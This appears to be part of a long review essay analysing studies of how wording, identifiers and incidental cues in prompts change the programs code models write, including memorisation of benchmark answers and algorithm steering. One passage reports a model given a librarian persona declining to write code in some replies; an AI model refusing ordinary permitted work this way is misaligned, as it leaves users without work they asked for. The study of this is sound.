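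A simpler explanation for most of the loss is that the ambiguous names are hard to read. A model that follows a program step by step has to track which variable holds which value, and it can easily confuse variables whose names are long strings of nearly identical characters. Misleading names are ordinary words that differ from each other. Across the four models, they lowered LiveCodeBench scores by 3.2 points on average, the least of any scheme, compared with 14.1 for the ambiguous names.

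It is also unclear which names would trigger recall of the old answer. ClassEval has longer and more descriptive identifiers, but almost all the old outputs came from LiveCodeBench. Models may have seen LiveCodeBench's problems more often, because contest problems and their solutions circulate widely online. Many LiveCodeBench programs also have a function name specific to one problem, such as `makeSmallestPalindrome`, which could identify the problem even if every variable had only one letter. Le and colleagues renamed functions and variables together, so we can't tell from their counts which of the two mattered.

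DeepSeek could have memorized some of the old answers despite its zero. A model that can reliably work out the new output will give it, even if it has memorized the old one. The test detects recall only where the model doesn't compute the new answer correctly or doesn't compute it at all.

### New inputs without a count of old outputs

More recent studies have tested models on new inputs to other sets of programs, but they measure accuracy, not how often a model gives the old output. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) made ten new inputs for each of 684 short programs from CRUXEval, a public benchmark for output prediction. GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, scored 99.1 per cent on the published inputs and 79.6 per cent on the new ones. The smaller GPT-5 Nano went from 96.8 to 96.6 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro from 99.1 to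 99.4.

Harder inputs would have hurt the other two models as well, so something specific to GPT-5.2 must be responsible. Stored answers would produce this pattern, but the settings might too. Spiess and colleagues ran each model with its provider's defaults, which may allow different amounts of step-by-step reasoning. Checking whether GPT-5.2's wrong predictions matched the published outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

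Wang, Wang and colleagues (*RepoReasoner*, 2026) did something similar with tests from whole software projects, where predicting an output means following code through several files. They changed the tests' input values and compared seven models on the old and new versions. With exactly the relevant files in the prompt, all seven did worse on the new version, by 3.0 to 8.8 percentage points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to partial memorisation. However, the tool that wrote the new tests was told to make them more complex and consider edge cases, and harder tests would lower scores even without memorisation.

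Another of their results counts against memory as the main cause. In a second condition, a search program chose the files, so some of the relevant code was often missing. Memorising the published outputs should have helped most here, because a model could then answer without the code. Instead, the gap between old and new tests shrank to at most 2.5 points, and one model did slightly better on the new tests. For Qwen-2.5-14B, the gap fell from 8.8 points to 1.3.

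## How can a variable name or a domain noun lead to the wrong algorithm?

A word can mislead a model that has learned to associate it with one method when the task needs another. Akli and colleagues proposed this explanation after making the wording of programming tasks vaguer. Hundreds of programs got worse, but nearly as many that had failed now passed. In their main example, a model failed a task about currency but solved it after they replaced "currency" with "resource".

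Both prompts in such a pair describe the same task, so there is no old answer to look for. The evidence is how the two programs differ and whether the changed words explain the difference.

### The currency example

The task comes from an AtCoder contest. Several countries are in a row, each with its own currency, and a man called Takahashi holds some of each. In every country but the last, he can pay a fixed amount of the local currency to get a fixed amount of the next country's, as often as he can afford. The program must print the largest amount of the last currency he can end up with.

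In the worked example he starts with 5, 7, 0 and 3 units of the four currencies. He can exchange 2 units of the first for 2 of the second, 4 of the second for 3 of the third, and 5 of the third for 2 of the fourth. AtCoder's *B - Foreign Exchange Editorial*, the official solution, goes through the countries from first to last and exchanges as much as possible at each one. This is safe because only the last currency counts, so he has no reason to keep any of the others.

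With the original wording, the model wrote a program that goes through the countries from last to first. The table shows Takahashi's holdings after each step.

| | Forward pass | Holdings | Backward pass | Holdings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 5, 7, 0, 3 | – | 5, 7, 0, 3 |
| Step 1 | Currency 1, two exchanges | 1, 11, 0, 3 | Currency 3, no exchange | 5, 7, 0, 3 |
| Step 2 | Currency 2, two exchanges | 1, 3, 6, 3 | Currency 2, one exchange | 5, 3, 3, 3 |
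| Step 3 | Currency 3, one exchange | 1, 3, 1, 5 | Currency 1, two exchanges | 1, 7, 3, 3 |

The forward pass ends with 5 units of the last currency, which is correct, and the backward pass ends with 3. The backward pass starts by trying to exchange the third currency, but Takahashi has none of it yet. Later steps give him 3 units of the third currency and raise the second to 7, which is enough to exchange the second again, but by then the program has already processed both. Only the first step of a backward pass can affect the answer, because only the third currency converts into the last, so the program would print 3 however much of the first currency Takahashi started with.

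The altered prompt replaced "countries" with "entities", "currency of country i" with "resource for entity i", and "pay" and "gain" with "give up" and "acquire". The model then wrote a forward pass and passed the tests. Akli and colleagues explain that "currency" brings finance to mind, where people naturally think of chains of conversions in reverse, while "resource" suggests no direction.

The original prompt ruled out the wrong program, since it states which way the exchanges run and its worked example has the answer 5. The evidence linking the error to the word "currency" is weaker. Several words changed together and nobody tested them one at a time, so "pay" or "countries" might have mattered just as much.

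It is also unclear what the model would have been recalling. The failed program makes the same kind of exchange as the correct one but loops in the wrong direction. Working backward makes sense for a related problem, finding how much one unit of each currency is worth in the last one, because you can start from the end and multiply the rates. But the failed program doesn't compute those values. An ordinary slip could produce the same program, and Akli and colleagues point to no training examples in which currency programs run backward.

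*Metaphor-Induced Algorithmic Steering* (Wang, 2026) reports a clearer case of a subject area affecting the choice of method. Wang gave Codex-5.2, a much newer model than the 2021 Codex, a programming problem set in microbiology. By default, the model used dynamic programming, which stores the answers to small cases and builds larger ones from them. When it also had medical guidance with a metaphor about reviewing a whole specimen, it switched to brute force, which tries every possibility. The program was slower but still correct, so this isn't the failure discussed here. The guidance also described a way of working, which is much more than the single noun "currency" does.

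### Three ways to change a prompt

The currency prompt is one of 3,651 altered prompts that Akli and colleagues had GPT-5 mini write for HumanEval's 164 tasks and 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Most tasks got three altered versions. The "lexical vagueness" version replaces precise words with broader ones, and may also rename functions and parameters or remove notes on each parameter's data type. The "under-specification" version deletes one constraint, and the third version adds typing errors and untidy formatting.

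One HumanEval task is to write a function `intersperse(numbers, delimeter)` that inserts a number between every two consecutive elements of a list (the misspelling is in the original). The vaguer version renames the function `place_between(items, filler)` and describes inserting a value between "neighboring entries". The under-specified version keeps the original names but specifies only that the number goes "into the input list". Both versions keep the worked example, in which 1, 2, 3 becomes 1, 4, 2, 4, 3, so a careful reader could still infer the missing rule.

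Another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, checked whether each prompt had changed as intended. At least 99 per cent of the vaguer and the untidy versions passed. Deleting exactly one constraint was harder, and 89 per cent of those versions passed on HumanEval and 85 per cent on LiveCodeBench. The same model rated whether a developer might plausibly have written each prompt, and only 61 per cent of the LiveCodeBench prompts with a deleted constraint passed. Three researchers then judged a sample of 100 altered prompts. They agreed with the model on 97 per cent of the judgements about whether the prompt had changed as intended and 86 per cent of those about plausibility.

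Even so, some altered prompts describe a different task. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The vaguer version says "different positive numbers", which allows fractions, so there is no smallest sum because one can always choose smaller fractions. The under-specified version drops "distinct positive", which allows negative numbers. A model can still pass by relying on the worked examples or on its knowledge of what such problems usually ask.

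Ten models wrote one program per prompt, using greedy decoding. Three were small open models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model): Qwen2.5-Coder, DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama. Five were larger open models with 15 to 34 billion, and the last two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 mini. (The flip counts name GPT-4o mini in place of GPT-5 mini. They match the changes in GPT-5 mini's scores, so this looks like a labelling error.)

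### Repairs and breakages

Vaguer wording lowered Pass@1 by an average of 7.1 percentage points on HumanEval but hardly at all on LiveCodeBench. The other two changes also lowered it much more on HumanEval than on LiveCodeBench.

| Change to the prompt | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Vaguer wording | −7.1 | −0.2 |
| One constraint deleted | −11.8 | −0.9 |
| Typing errors and untidy formatting | −1.5 | −0.4 |

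Akli and colleagues attribute the contrast to the overlapping information in LiveCodeBench's fuller prompts. The small average change on LiveCodeBench does not mean that the models ignored the new wording, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Across the ten models, the vaguer prompts turned 411 failures into passes and 430 passes into failures, changing about 8 per cent of all results. On HumanEval, they turned 79 failures into passes and 195 passes into failures.

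Difficulty explains much of this difference. On average, the models passed 73 per cent of the original HumanEval tasks but 24 per cent of the LiveCodeBench problems. So many failures create many more chances for a repair, and dividing each count by the number of programs that could have flipped changes the comparison.

| Effect of vaguer wording | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Passing programs that broke | 16% | 17% |
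| Failing programs that became correct | 18% | 5% |

Vague wording was about as likely to break a correct program on LiveCodeBench as on HumanEval, and for eight of the ten models it was more likely to do so on LiveCodeBench. LiveCodeBench's fuller prompts therefore don't seem to have protected correct solutions from vague wording. Instead, repairs among a much larger pool of failed programs made up for the losses. LiveCodeBench programs are usually harder to write and may break more easily, so the fuller prompts could still be giving some protection that doesn't show in these figures. The results for deleting a constraint fit the idea that fuller prompts offer protection better, since deletion broke about 20 per cent of the correct programs on HumanEval and 15 per cent on LiveCodeBench.

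Some of the 411 repairs will be cases where the model was about as likely to succeed as to fail, so any rewording could have changed the result. Akli and colleagues therefore looked for problems that vaguer wording repaired in more than one model. They found 69, and in 33 of these no other model got worse. If a word misleads models because of what they all saw in training, we would expect it to mislead several of them. Yet only 15 problems improved in three or more models, and only one in four or more. Many of the weaker models couldn't have solved these problems under any wording, which limits the overlap.

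Akli and colleagues also recorded the main change in the prompt for most of the 69 problems. It was a new variable name or term in 33 cases, a rephrased task description in 27, a new description of the input or output in 6, and a replaced domain noun in only 2. Terms and domain nouns can be hard to tell apart, but by this count cases like the currency example are rare.

Poor test coverage probably doesn't explain the repairs. On average, the tests ran about 92 per cent of the lines in the repaired programs, much the same as in the programs that broke. However, a test can run a faulty line without exposing the fault.

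### New function names and new descriptions

The vaguer HumanEval prompts changed both the description and the function name. To separate the two effects, Akli and colleagues also tested a version with the new description and the old function name. The table shows each model's original Pass@1, then the change in percentage points from the new description and the further change from the new name. Models are sorted by how much they lost from the new name, largest loss first.

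| Model | Original | Effect of new description | Further effect of new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 72.6 | −3.1 | −9.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 | +0.6 | −7.3 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 37.2 | −2.4 | −5.5 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 72.0 | +1.2 | −4.9 |
| Codestral 22B | 72.6 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 82.3 | −4.3 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.3 | −5.4 | −1.9 |
| StarCoder2 15B | 65.9 | −11.0 | −0.6 |
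| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 85.4 | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.2 | −9.7 | +3.6 |

(For DeepSeek-Coder 33B, the paper prints effects of −3.7 and +1.2, which don't match the scores it reports for that model. The effects in the table follow from the scores.)

On average, the new descriptions lowered scores by 3.9 points and the new names by 3.2. Akli and colleagues conclude that the name matters most to small models, which they think use it to retrieve memorised solutions. The result for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B fits that conclusion, but the table doesn't show a consistent pattern by size. Renaming lowered Claude Sonnet 4's score by 7.3 points, or 12 of the 164 tasks, a larger drop than for two of the three small models. The smallest Qwen model's score fell more with the new descriptions than with the new names, and CodeLlama 34B's score rose with the new names.

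The name effect may also depend on the order of the changes. Every function got its new name after its description had become vaguer. Mouselinos and colleagues found that the name and the keywords in the description could partly substitute for each other in Codex, so a new name might do less harm if the description stayed the same.

A loss after renaming is also the opposite of what happened in the currency example. It means the old name was helping, perhaps only because `intersperse` describes the task more precisely than "place between" does.

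The size of the drop on HumanEval did not depend on how much of the prompt's text had changed. Akli and colleagues take this as a sign that models depend on wording they have memorised. But we would also expect this result if some words matter much more than others. For example, losing "consecutive" could cause a larger drop than replacing twenty other words with harmless synonyms.

### The causes assigned to 52 repairs

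The claim that words in a prompt can mislead a model rests mainly on a close reading of one model's programs. With vaguer prompts, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote correct programs in 52 LiveCodeBench cases where it had failed before. Akli and colleagues compared the failed and correct programs in each pair and assigned a cause.

| Assigned cause | Programs | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new variable name stopped the model from retrieving a memorised wrong solution | 14 | `s` became `seq` |
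| A more general term led to a better template | 14 | "graph" became "network", "boxes" became "containers" |
| A new function name led to a full rewrite | 7 | The rewrite happened to fix an error in reading input or at a boundary |
| Softer algorithmic wording allowed a simpler method | 5 | "find minimum" became "smallest possible" |
| A new description of the input fixed the code that reads it | 5 | The old code had misread the input or used wrong positions |
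| A reworded constraint was clearer | 4 | "divisors smaller than *x*" |
| Chance, or no clear cause | 3 | – |

Akli and colleagues assigned these causes after the fact and did not test them by changing one word at a time. They call their study "hypothesis-generating rather than hypothesis-confirming".

Even if the table's explanations are correct, only 33 of the 52 repairs came from the model retrieving a different solution or choosing a different method. Of these, 14 involved new variable names, 14 involved general terms and 5 involved softer wording. In most of the others, the model fixed an error in how it read the input or handled a boundary, or the new wording was clearer than the old. Repairs that came from clearer wording are not evidence that vagueness helps.

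In Akli and colleagues' table, the 14 general terms lead to standard templates, such as breadth-first search and the knapsack table. Akli and colleagues write that removing a misleading cue forces the model to reason from the structure of the problem, but a model that drops a problem-specific shortcut and writes breadth-first search instead may just have recalled a more suitable template.

Oddly, "network" prompts models to use breadth-first search more reliably than "graph" does, even though textbooks use "graph" when they teach that algorithm. If models choose solutions by word association, "graph" should work better. Perhaps "graph" is so common in contest problems that models also associate it with many narrow tricks, but someone could have explained the opposite result equally well.

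The variable names are harder still to interpret. The letter `s` appears in many programs, usually as the name of a string, so it can't identify a particular stored solution by itself. In another example, `n` and `x` became `a` and `b`, another pair of nearly meaningless letters. Such letters do have conventional uses (`n` is usually a count), and one could combine with the rest of the prompt to suggest a familiar problem. But a change this small could also affect the output at random. Akli and colleagues attribute only three of the 52 repairs to chance or an unclear cause.

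The choice of model matters too. Of the ten models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B had the best ratio of repairs to breakages, 52 to 35. Nobody assigned causes to the 35 programs that broke. Reading them in the same way might have turned up vague words that led the model to the wrong template, and without that comparison we can't tell whether specific words mislead this model more often than vague ones do. (The paper's conclusion credits the causes to 47 problems that improved in several models, but the cause tables cover all the repairs in one model each.)

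The five cases of softer wording have a parallel in constraint programming, where the programmer lists the conditions that a solution must meet and separate software searches for one. *When Words Change the Model* (2025) reports a test that reworded the goal of a puzzle about placing queens on a board, in particular by adding the word "maximize", but kept the puzzle's structure. Language models then wrote a program that searches for the best arrangement, although the rest of the description implied that this was the wrong approach. The suspect word is much easier to pick out here than in the currency prompt, and its link to the error is obvious because "maximize" is the standard word for that kind of search.

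In the same study, changing the subject area did not clearly stop the models from recalling a familiar problem. The experimenters changed a well-known task about sequencing cars on a production line to one about assembling knapsacks with accessories. They suspected that the models were still drawing on the car problem, because the description of one constraint had stayed very similar. Details other than the domain noun can also make a task look familiar.

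### When the cue is a numerical limit

Deleting a constraint can also repair a program. Akli and colleagues assigned causes to 54 LiveCodeBench programs that Claude Sonnet 4 got right only after a constraint was deleted. The same change broke 69 of the model's programs, and again they did not assign causes to those.

| Assigned cause | Cases | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The constraint led the model to expect the wrong input format | 21 | The algorithm was right all along |
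| The constraint suggested a wrong algorithm | 19 | A limit or condition called up a memorised shortcut |
| The limit pushed the model towards a faster method with a bug | 9 | Without the limit it wrote a simpler, more general program |
| No identifiable link | 4 | – |
| The words of the constraint matched a memorised template | 1 | – |

The largest group of errors comes from how programs read their input, not from their algorithms. For example, a program that splits the input line `[3, 1, 2]` at the spaces gets pieces such as `[3,`, which it can't turn into numbers. According to Akli and colleagues, a constraint such as 1 ≤ `nums[i]` ≤ 10⁵ made the model expect a list without brackets. The published execution rates (the share of programs that run without crashing) for LiveCodeBench don't show how common such errors are. They are almost always exactly 0.1 points above Pass@1, as though the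 software had counted nearly every wrong answer as a failed run.

In the other large group, the constraint affected the method. Models have good reason to consider limits when choosing a method, as contest programmers do, because one that is fast enough for a hundred items may take hours for a million. A condition can also make a special technique available. In one case, the prompt specified that a number *M* was prime, and the model used modular inverses, which allow division when the program keeps only remainders after division by *M*. When *M* is prime, every nonzero remainder has an inverse. The condition had suggested a valid technique, but the problem needed dynamic programming.

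### The road example

Akli and colleagues' most detailed case is another AtCoder problem. Roads of different lengths connect some cities, with exactly one route between any two. The program must find the shortest journey that visits every city, starting and ending anywhere.

The official solution from AtCoder first considers a round trip. Closing any road would split the map in two, so a traveller who visits every city and returns home must use each road at least twice. A tour that explores each branch and comes back uses each road exactly twice, so the shortest round trip is twice the total length of the roads. In this problem the traveller doesn't have to return, and saves the most by starting at one end of the longest path on the map and finishing at the other. The answer is therefore

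2 × (total length) − (longest path)

To find the length of the longest path, a program can start at any city, find the city farthest from it, and then find the city farthest from that one. The length is the distance between the last two cities.

In the worked example, the total length is 9, the longest path is 7 and the longest single road is 4. One map that fits has a central city with roads of length 2, 3 and 4 to three other cities. The traveller starts at the city at distance 3, goes to the centre, visits the city at distance 2 and comes back, then takes the road of length 4. The journey is 3 + 2 + 2 + 4 = 11, which equals 2 × 9 − 7. With the original prompt, the model subtracted the longest road instead of the longest path and got 2 × 9 − 4 = 14.

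The altered prompt left out the line limiting each road's length to 10⁹. The model then searched for the longest path in two passes and got 11. Akli and colleagues argue that this limit, together with a note saying "Beware overflow", had led the model to the shortcut. Overflow happens when a number is too large for the space a program reserves for it.

It's hard to see how that would work. Both programs compute twice the total length, the largest number involved, so the shortcut does nothing to prevent overflow. The deletion also left the warning in place, in the part of the prompt with the worked example, so the model presumably still saw it when it wrote the correct program.

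When the traveller can start anywhere, the shortcut is correct only for maps with two cities. With three or more, the longest path always includes at least one road besides the longest, so subtracting only the longest road takes off too little. Akli and colleagues describe the shortcut as correct only for star-shaped maps, in which every road meets at one central city, but it fails on the map with roads of 2, 3 and 4, which is a star.

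The shortcut does give the right answer on a star if the traveller has to start at the central city. On this map the journey would then be 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 14, which is what the model's program printed. The model may have recalled a solution to that version of the problem, or it may have missed that the traveller could start in any city. The two programs aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and the limit of 10⁹ has no obvious role in either explanation.

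## Do incidental words change the choice of algorithm when several are correct?

Many tasks have several standard solutions, and a team name or a random code in the prompt might change which one the model writes. An ordinary mistake could explain the difference in the currency and road tasks, where one program was right and the other wrong, but it can't explain a switch between two correct programs.

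Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Invisible Lottery*, tested whether incidental words change a model's choice of algorithm in 46,535 runs on 11 tasks, including shortest paths, tree traversal and Fibonacci numbers. The wording of each task was fixed, and every prompt except the baseline added a cue, such as a project codename, an imported library, a role for the model to play or a priority like speed. The study used 15 model configurations, made up of 11 models and four variants stored with different numerical precision. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash and GLM-4.7 ran through online services five times on each prompt, and the others ran once on each prompt.

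### Measuring the choice

Narula and colleagues sorted the programs into algorithm families with a classifier that compares each program's syntax tree with hand-written patterns. A function that calls itself, for example, points to recursion. The steering effect of a cue *c* on a family *a* is the change in that family's share of the programs, in percentage points, when only the cue changes:

Δ = P(*a* | task, *c*) − P(*a* | task, no cue)

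The clearest results come from tree traversal. Each item in a binary tree has up to two branches, and the program must list the left branch, then the item, then the right branch. A recursive program calls itself on each branch, while a program with an explicit stack keeps its own list of items to return to. Morris traversal temporarily changes the tree's links to find the way back, so it needs almost no extra memory.

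| Priority in the prompt | Recursion | Explicit stack | Morris traversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 88.6% | 11.4% | – |
| None | 54.3% | 45.7% | – |
| Correctness | 31.4% | 68.6% | – |
| Speed | – | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| Low memory | – | 34.3% | 65.7% |

The readability cue has a steering effect of 34.3 points on recursion, and the share of programs that use recursion ranges from 0 to 89 per cent across the five prompts. All 175 programs passed the tests. Each row pools 35 runs, five from each online model and one from each of the other ten configurations, so if all five runs from one online model switch to or from recursion, the row's percentage changes by about 14 points.

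Pass@1 doesn't detect a change of algorithm when both algorithms are correct. On a HumanEval task about listing prime numbers, Claude used a sieve, which crosses out multiples, in all five runs with a cue about performance. With a cue about readability, it used trial division in all five. Every program passed. *Skeleton Coding* (2026) proves that adding more tests that check only outputs would not help. If only 30 per cent of a model's correct programs use an acceptable method, passing any number of these tests can't raise the chance of an acceptable program above 30 per cent.

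The measure depends on the classifier's accuracy. In a check of 100 programs, the classifier's labels matched the reference labels 87 per cent of the time, with agreement ranging from about 95 per cent for tree traversal to 82 per cent for programs that evaluate arithmetic expressions. Errors on that scale can't produce an 89-point swing in tree traversal, but they matter more for small shifts and for families that look alike.

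A stress test raises further doubts about the labels. Narula and colleagues ran the Fibonacci programs for *n* = 36 with a one-second limit. Naive recursion recomputes the same values and needs about 48 million function calls, which normally takes Python longer than a second. Yet 92 per cent of the programs labelled naive recursion finished in time. Recursion that stores its results needs fewer than a hundred calls, but half of the programs with that label failed. Either the classifier confused the two families or the test did not work as described.

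Jangra and Muresan (2026) point out in *DivAlgo* that writing patterns by hand also limited the study to 11 tasks. Their own benchmark has 1,000 test problems and uses a trained similarity measure to estimate the number of distinct algorithms in a set of solutions. The estimate is 14.27 for human programmers but only 4.84 for the most varied of 24 models, although each model wrote 50 solutions per problem and the typical human set had 25. Without special prompting, models return to a small number of methods, and a cue may only be moving them among those few.

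### Cues that should matter and cues that should not

The memory cue in the tree experiment, "runs on embedded devices with very limited RAM", is hardly incidental, since it would lead a good programmer to consider Morris traversal too. The swing from 0 to 89 per cent mostly shows models responding to a stated priority.

To compare types of cue, Narula and colleagues took the family whose share varied most for each model, task and cue type, and subtracted its lowest share from its highest. Over 930 combinations, this range had a median of 40 points and a mean of 50. For the four cue types that carry information about the job (priorities, roles, project contexts and imports), the mean was 67 points and the median was 100. Two other types were meant to be irrelevant, one made up of random identifiers and the other of team names, project codenames and colours. Their mean was 26 points, but their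 median was 0, so these cues changed nothing in at least half of their combinations.

Part of the 26 points must be noise, because the range is the gap between the two most different prompts, and chance variation always widens it. The random identifiers had ten conditions, including the baseline, with five runs each. If a model wrote recursion in 90 per cent of its runs whatever the identifier, the range would average about 33 points by chance alone.

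For about five prompts in six, repeated runs of an online model never produced two different algorithm families. Narula and colleagues also ran six prompts 20 times each with Claude and GPT-4o, and each model chose the same family in all 20 runs of each prompt. But none of those six prompts had an irrelevant cue, so nobody knows how much of the 26 points would remain after subtracting run-to-run variation.

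GPT-5's runs may have been noisier than the others. The study reports a temperature of 0 for all the online models, but a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5 models*, quotes an error message showing that GPT-5 mini accepts only the default temperature of 1. If GPT-5 has the same restriction, its programs were random samples. Its results are consistent with this, since 14 per cent of its ranges fell between 15 and 30 points, which with five runs usually means that a single program differed. Gemini had almost no ranges of that size, and in nearly every combination it switched either completely or not at all.

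Complete switches like Gemini's are too large to come from a few stray runs, but they don't show that a cue has a strong influence. When two algorithms are almost equally likely, a small change in their probabilities can make greedy decoding switch completely from one to the other. Sampling many programs at a higher temperature would show how much the cue changes those probabilities. Narula and colleagues raised the temperature for two models and report that steering persisted, but they ran those models only once per prompt. With one run, an algorithm family's share is always 0 or 100 per cent, so if two programs use different families by chance, the difference counts as a 100-point shift.

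The best evidence that irrelevant text matters comes from the Fibonacci task. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it, so a program can save memory by keeping only the last two. The models used this method in 35 per cent of programs when the prompt had no cue, and in 68 to 84 per cent when it included a random identifier. The no-cue figure is unstable, but it was still well below 68 in two other parts of the study, at 46 per cent. Since every identifier made the models more likely to write the same conventional program, the presence of an extra line seems to have mattered more than its content.

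### Meaning or typography?

Another Fibonacci experiment varied the form of a cue while keeping its meaning, for example "time-critical" and "TIME-CRITICAL!!". The outcome of interest was how often the models used matrix exponentiation, a faster method for large *n*. It starts from a two-by-two table of numbers whose powers contain the Fibonacci numbers:

M = [[1, 1], [1, 0]], and M*ⁿ* = [[F(*n*+1), F(*n*)], [F(*n*), F(*n*−1)]]

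Squaring M three times gives M², M⁴ and then M⁸, which contains F(8) = 21. Computing the millionth Fibonacci number this way takes about 20 squarings, while a simple loop takes a million steps.

| Form of the cue | Matrix exponentiation |
|---|---|
| No cue | 0.0% |
| "Performance sensitive" | 17.1% |
| "Time critical", in capitals | 14.3% |
| "Time critical", code style | 14.7% |
| "Time critical", natural language | 40.6% |

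Narula and colleagues conclude that a cue's meaning drives the choice of algorithm and that its surface form adds almost nothing. The claim about meaning fits the table, because every version of the cue raised the figure from zero. But versions with the same meaning range from 14 to 41 per cent, so it is hard to accept that surface form adds almost nothing.

This gap doesn't prove that form matters, either. It amounts to about eight programs, which could all have come from two of the online models. The lower figures of 14 and 15 per cent correspond to five programs each, so they could come from one model. (Claude's most common choice with the code-style version was matrix exponentiation.) The result for random identifiers also limits the claim about meaning, since a large shift accompanied them even though they contain no information about speed, memory or style.

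### When the cue leads to a failure

Some cues changed whether the program worked. In one role, the model was a computer science professor who prefers "algorithms with proven bounds". GPT-5 in this role tried matrix exponentiation in four of five runs on the Fibonacci task and failed the tests in all five. When asked for matrix exponentiation by name, GPT-5 wrote it in all five runs and passed every time.

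GPT-5 was therefore able to write the algorithm, despite its failures. The persona made it more likely to recall matrix exponentiation, but it still had to write the algorithm correctly. Unlike in the median example, where the recalled method was wrong for the task, the method here was suitable, so the errors must be in the details of the program.

Those details are probably the first few numbers. Of 17 matrix programs in the study that failed the tests, 15 went wrong at *n* ≤ 2. For example, a program can compute M to the power *n* − 1 and return the top-left number, which is correct from *n* = 1 onwards. For *n* = 0 the power is −1, so a typical loop for computing powers never runs, and the program returns 1 instead of 0.

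It is less clear why the persona made such errors more likely. The choice of algorithm can't explain every failure, because GPT-5's fifth run failed without using matrix exponentiation. The persona may have affected the programs in some other way. The successful prompts named the algorithm and left out the persona, so a prompt that named the algorithm but kept the persona would help separate these explanations.

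It is also a small and striking result picked from a very large set. A split of 0 out of 5 against 5 out of 5 would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time in a single comparison, but the study had thousands of combinations of prompt and model. With the academic persona, GPT-4o chose matrix exponentiation in two of the first five runs but in none of the 20 that Narula and colleagues ran later, possibly because the provider had updated the model. They did not repeat the GPT-5 runs in the same way.

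The professor persona affected other models differently. Claude used matrix exponentiation and passed every time, while Gemini wrote naive recursion and also passed. Across all configurations, the pass rate was 80 per cent with this persona and 100 per cent without one, but GPT-5 accounts for five of the seven failures. *The Invisible Lottery* warns that expert personas can reduce reliability in general, but that warning is therefore based largely on one model and one task.

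Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, also found that the effect depended on the model. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the biography of a research librarian, with no instructions about code. Opus's average score fell from 0.92 to 0.67, mainly because it often said it was not a programmer, and 12 of its 60 replies contained no code. GPT-5.5's score fell only from 0.97 to 0.95. The persona affected whether the model would do the task, which has little to do with recalling an algorithm.

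*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) found smaller effects from facts about the user. Adding details such as nationality and gender to LiveCodeBench prompts lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by an average of 1.5 points and raised GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.4 to 5.7. The study did not classify the programs by algorithm, so the models may have switched algorithms more often than these scores suggest.

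A cue does seem to have led models to an unsuitable algorithm in the rate limiter task. A rate limiter accepts or refuses a request depending on how many others arrived within a recent period. When the prompt stated no priority, 90 per cent of the classified programs kept an exact record of recent requests. When it asked for low memory use, 71 per cent used bucketed counters, which store only the total number of requests in each interval, and the pass rate fell from 68 to 11 per cent. The published percentages imply that 20 programs used bucketed counters under the low-memory prompt and that only four programs passed by any method, so at least 16 of the 20 failed.

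This task needs exact arrival times, which bucketed counters discard to save memory. However, the same cue cut the pass rate on a task about moving sums from 91 to 26 per cent, while the share of solutions using the main algorithm fell by only 5 points. Some of the rate limiter's failures may therefore be unrelated to the choice of algorithm.

The riskier program can also do better on tests. Python's `eval` function runs text as code. It is a quick way to work out an expression such as "2 + 3 * 4", but a malicious user could supply a harmful command instead. Programs used `eval` in 70 per cent of cases when the prompt described a prototype and in 6 per cent when it described an interview. The pass rate was 97 per cent for the prototype prompts and 63 per cent for the interview prompts, which conflicts with Narula and colleagues' explanation that `eval` caused the low pass rate on this task.

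### Naming the algorithm

The most reliable remedy in the study was to ask for the algorithm by name. Narula and colleagues tried this in 120 runs across three tasks and three of the online models, and every program passed. The classifier's label matched the request exactly in 73 runs, or in 118 if near-synonyms such as "dynamic programming" and "bottom-up tabulation" count as matches. In the other two runs, GPT-5 used an explicit stack when the prompt asked for Morris traversal.

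According to the conference's plain-language summary of *The Invisible Lottery*, naming the algorithm "eliminates the lottery". The experiment did not test this directly, because its prompts did not pair the name with distracting cues. The perfect pass rate is also only a small improvement, since models already passed more than 99 per cent of tree traversal runs.

*Precedent or Intent?* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that an explicit request can overcome competing context. In the study, coding agents extended a small web application in which either of two implementations would pass the tests, such as a dictionary lookup or a chain of `if` statements. With no relevant examples in the code, four agents made the same default choices in 359 of 360 trials. When all the existing files did the opposite, the agents followed the files in 359 of 360 trials. The prompt had asked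 them to follow the existing conventions, so they were following instructions more than being distracted by the existing code.

Zhu and colleagues then tested whether guidance could make two of the agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Sol, depart from the existing code. A written rule that took priority over the files worked in 59 of 60 trials, and a code example with no stated priority worked in 38. Without guidance, the agents never departed from the files. These trials concerned the format of the program's output, so they don't show that naming an algorithm would work equally well against a misleading cue.

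Naming an algorithm also helps only if the model can write it for the language and input at hand. Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026), in *Are you Synthesizing or Recalling?*, asked 15 mostly small models for 77 well-known algorithms by name, in seven programming languages. Only 41.2 per cent of the programs printed exactly the expected output. Results for the same algorithm could fall by more than 10 points when the prompt presented a network as a table instead of a list of connections.

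The user also has to know which algorithm to name. That is easy for tree traversal, because textbooks list the options. But the difficulty in the currency task was seeing that the exchanges should run from the first country to the last, and a user who could put that in the prompt would already have solved most of the problem.

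## What happens inside the model when a word calls up a solution?

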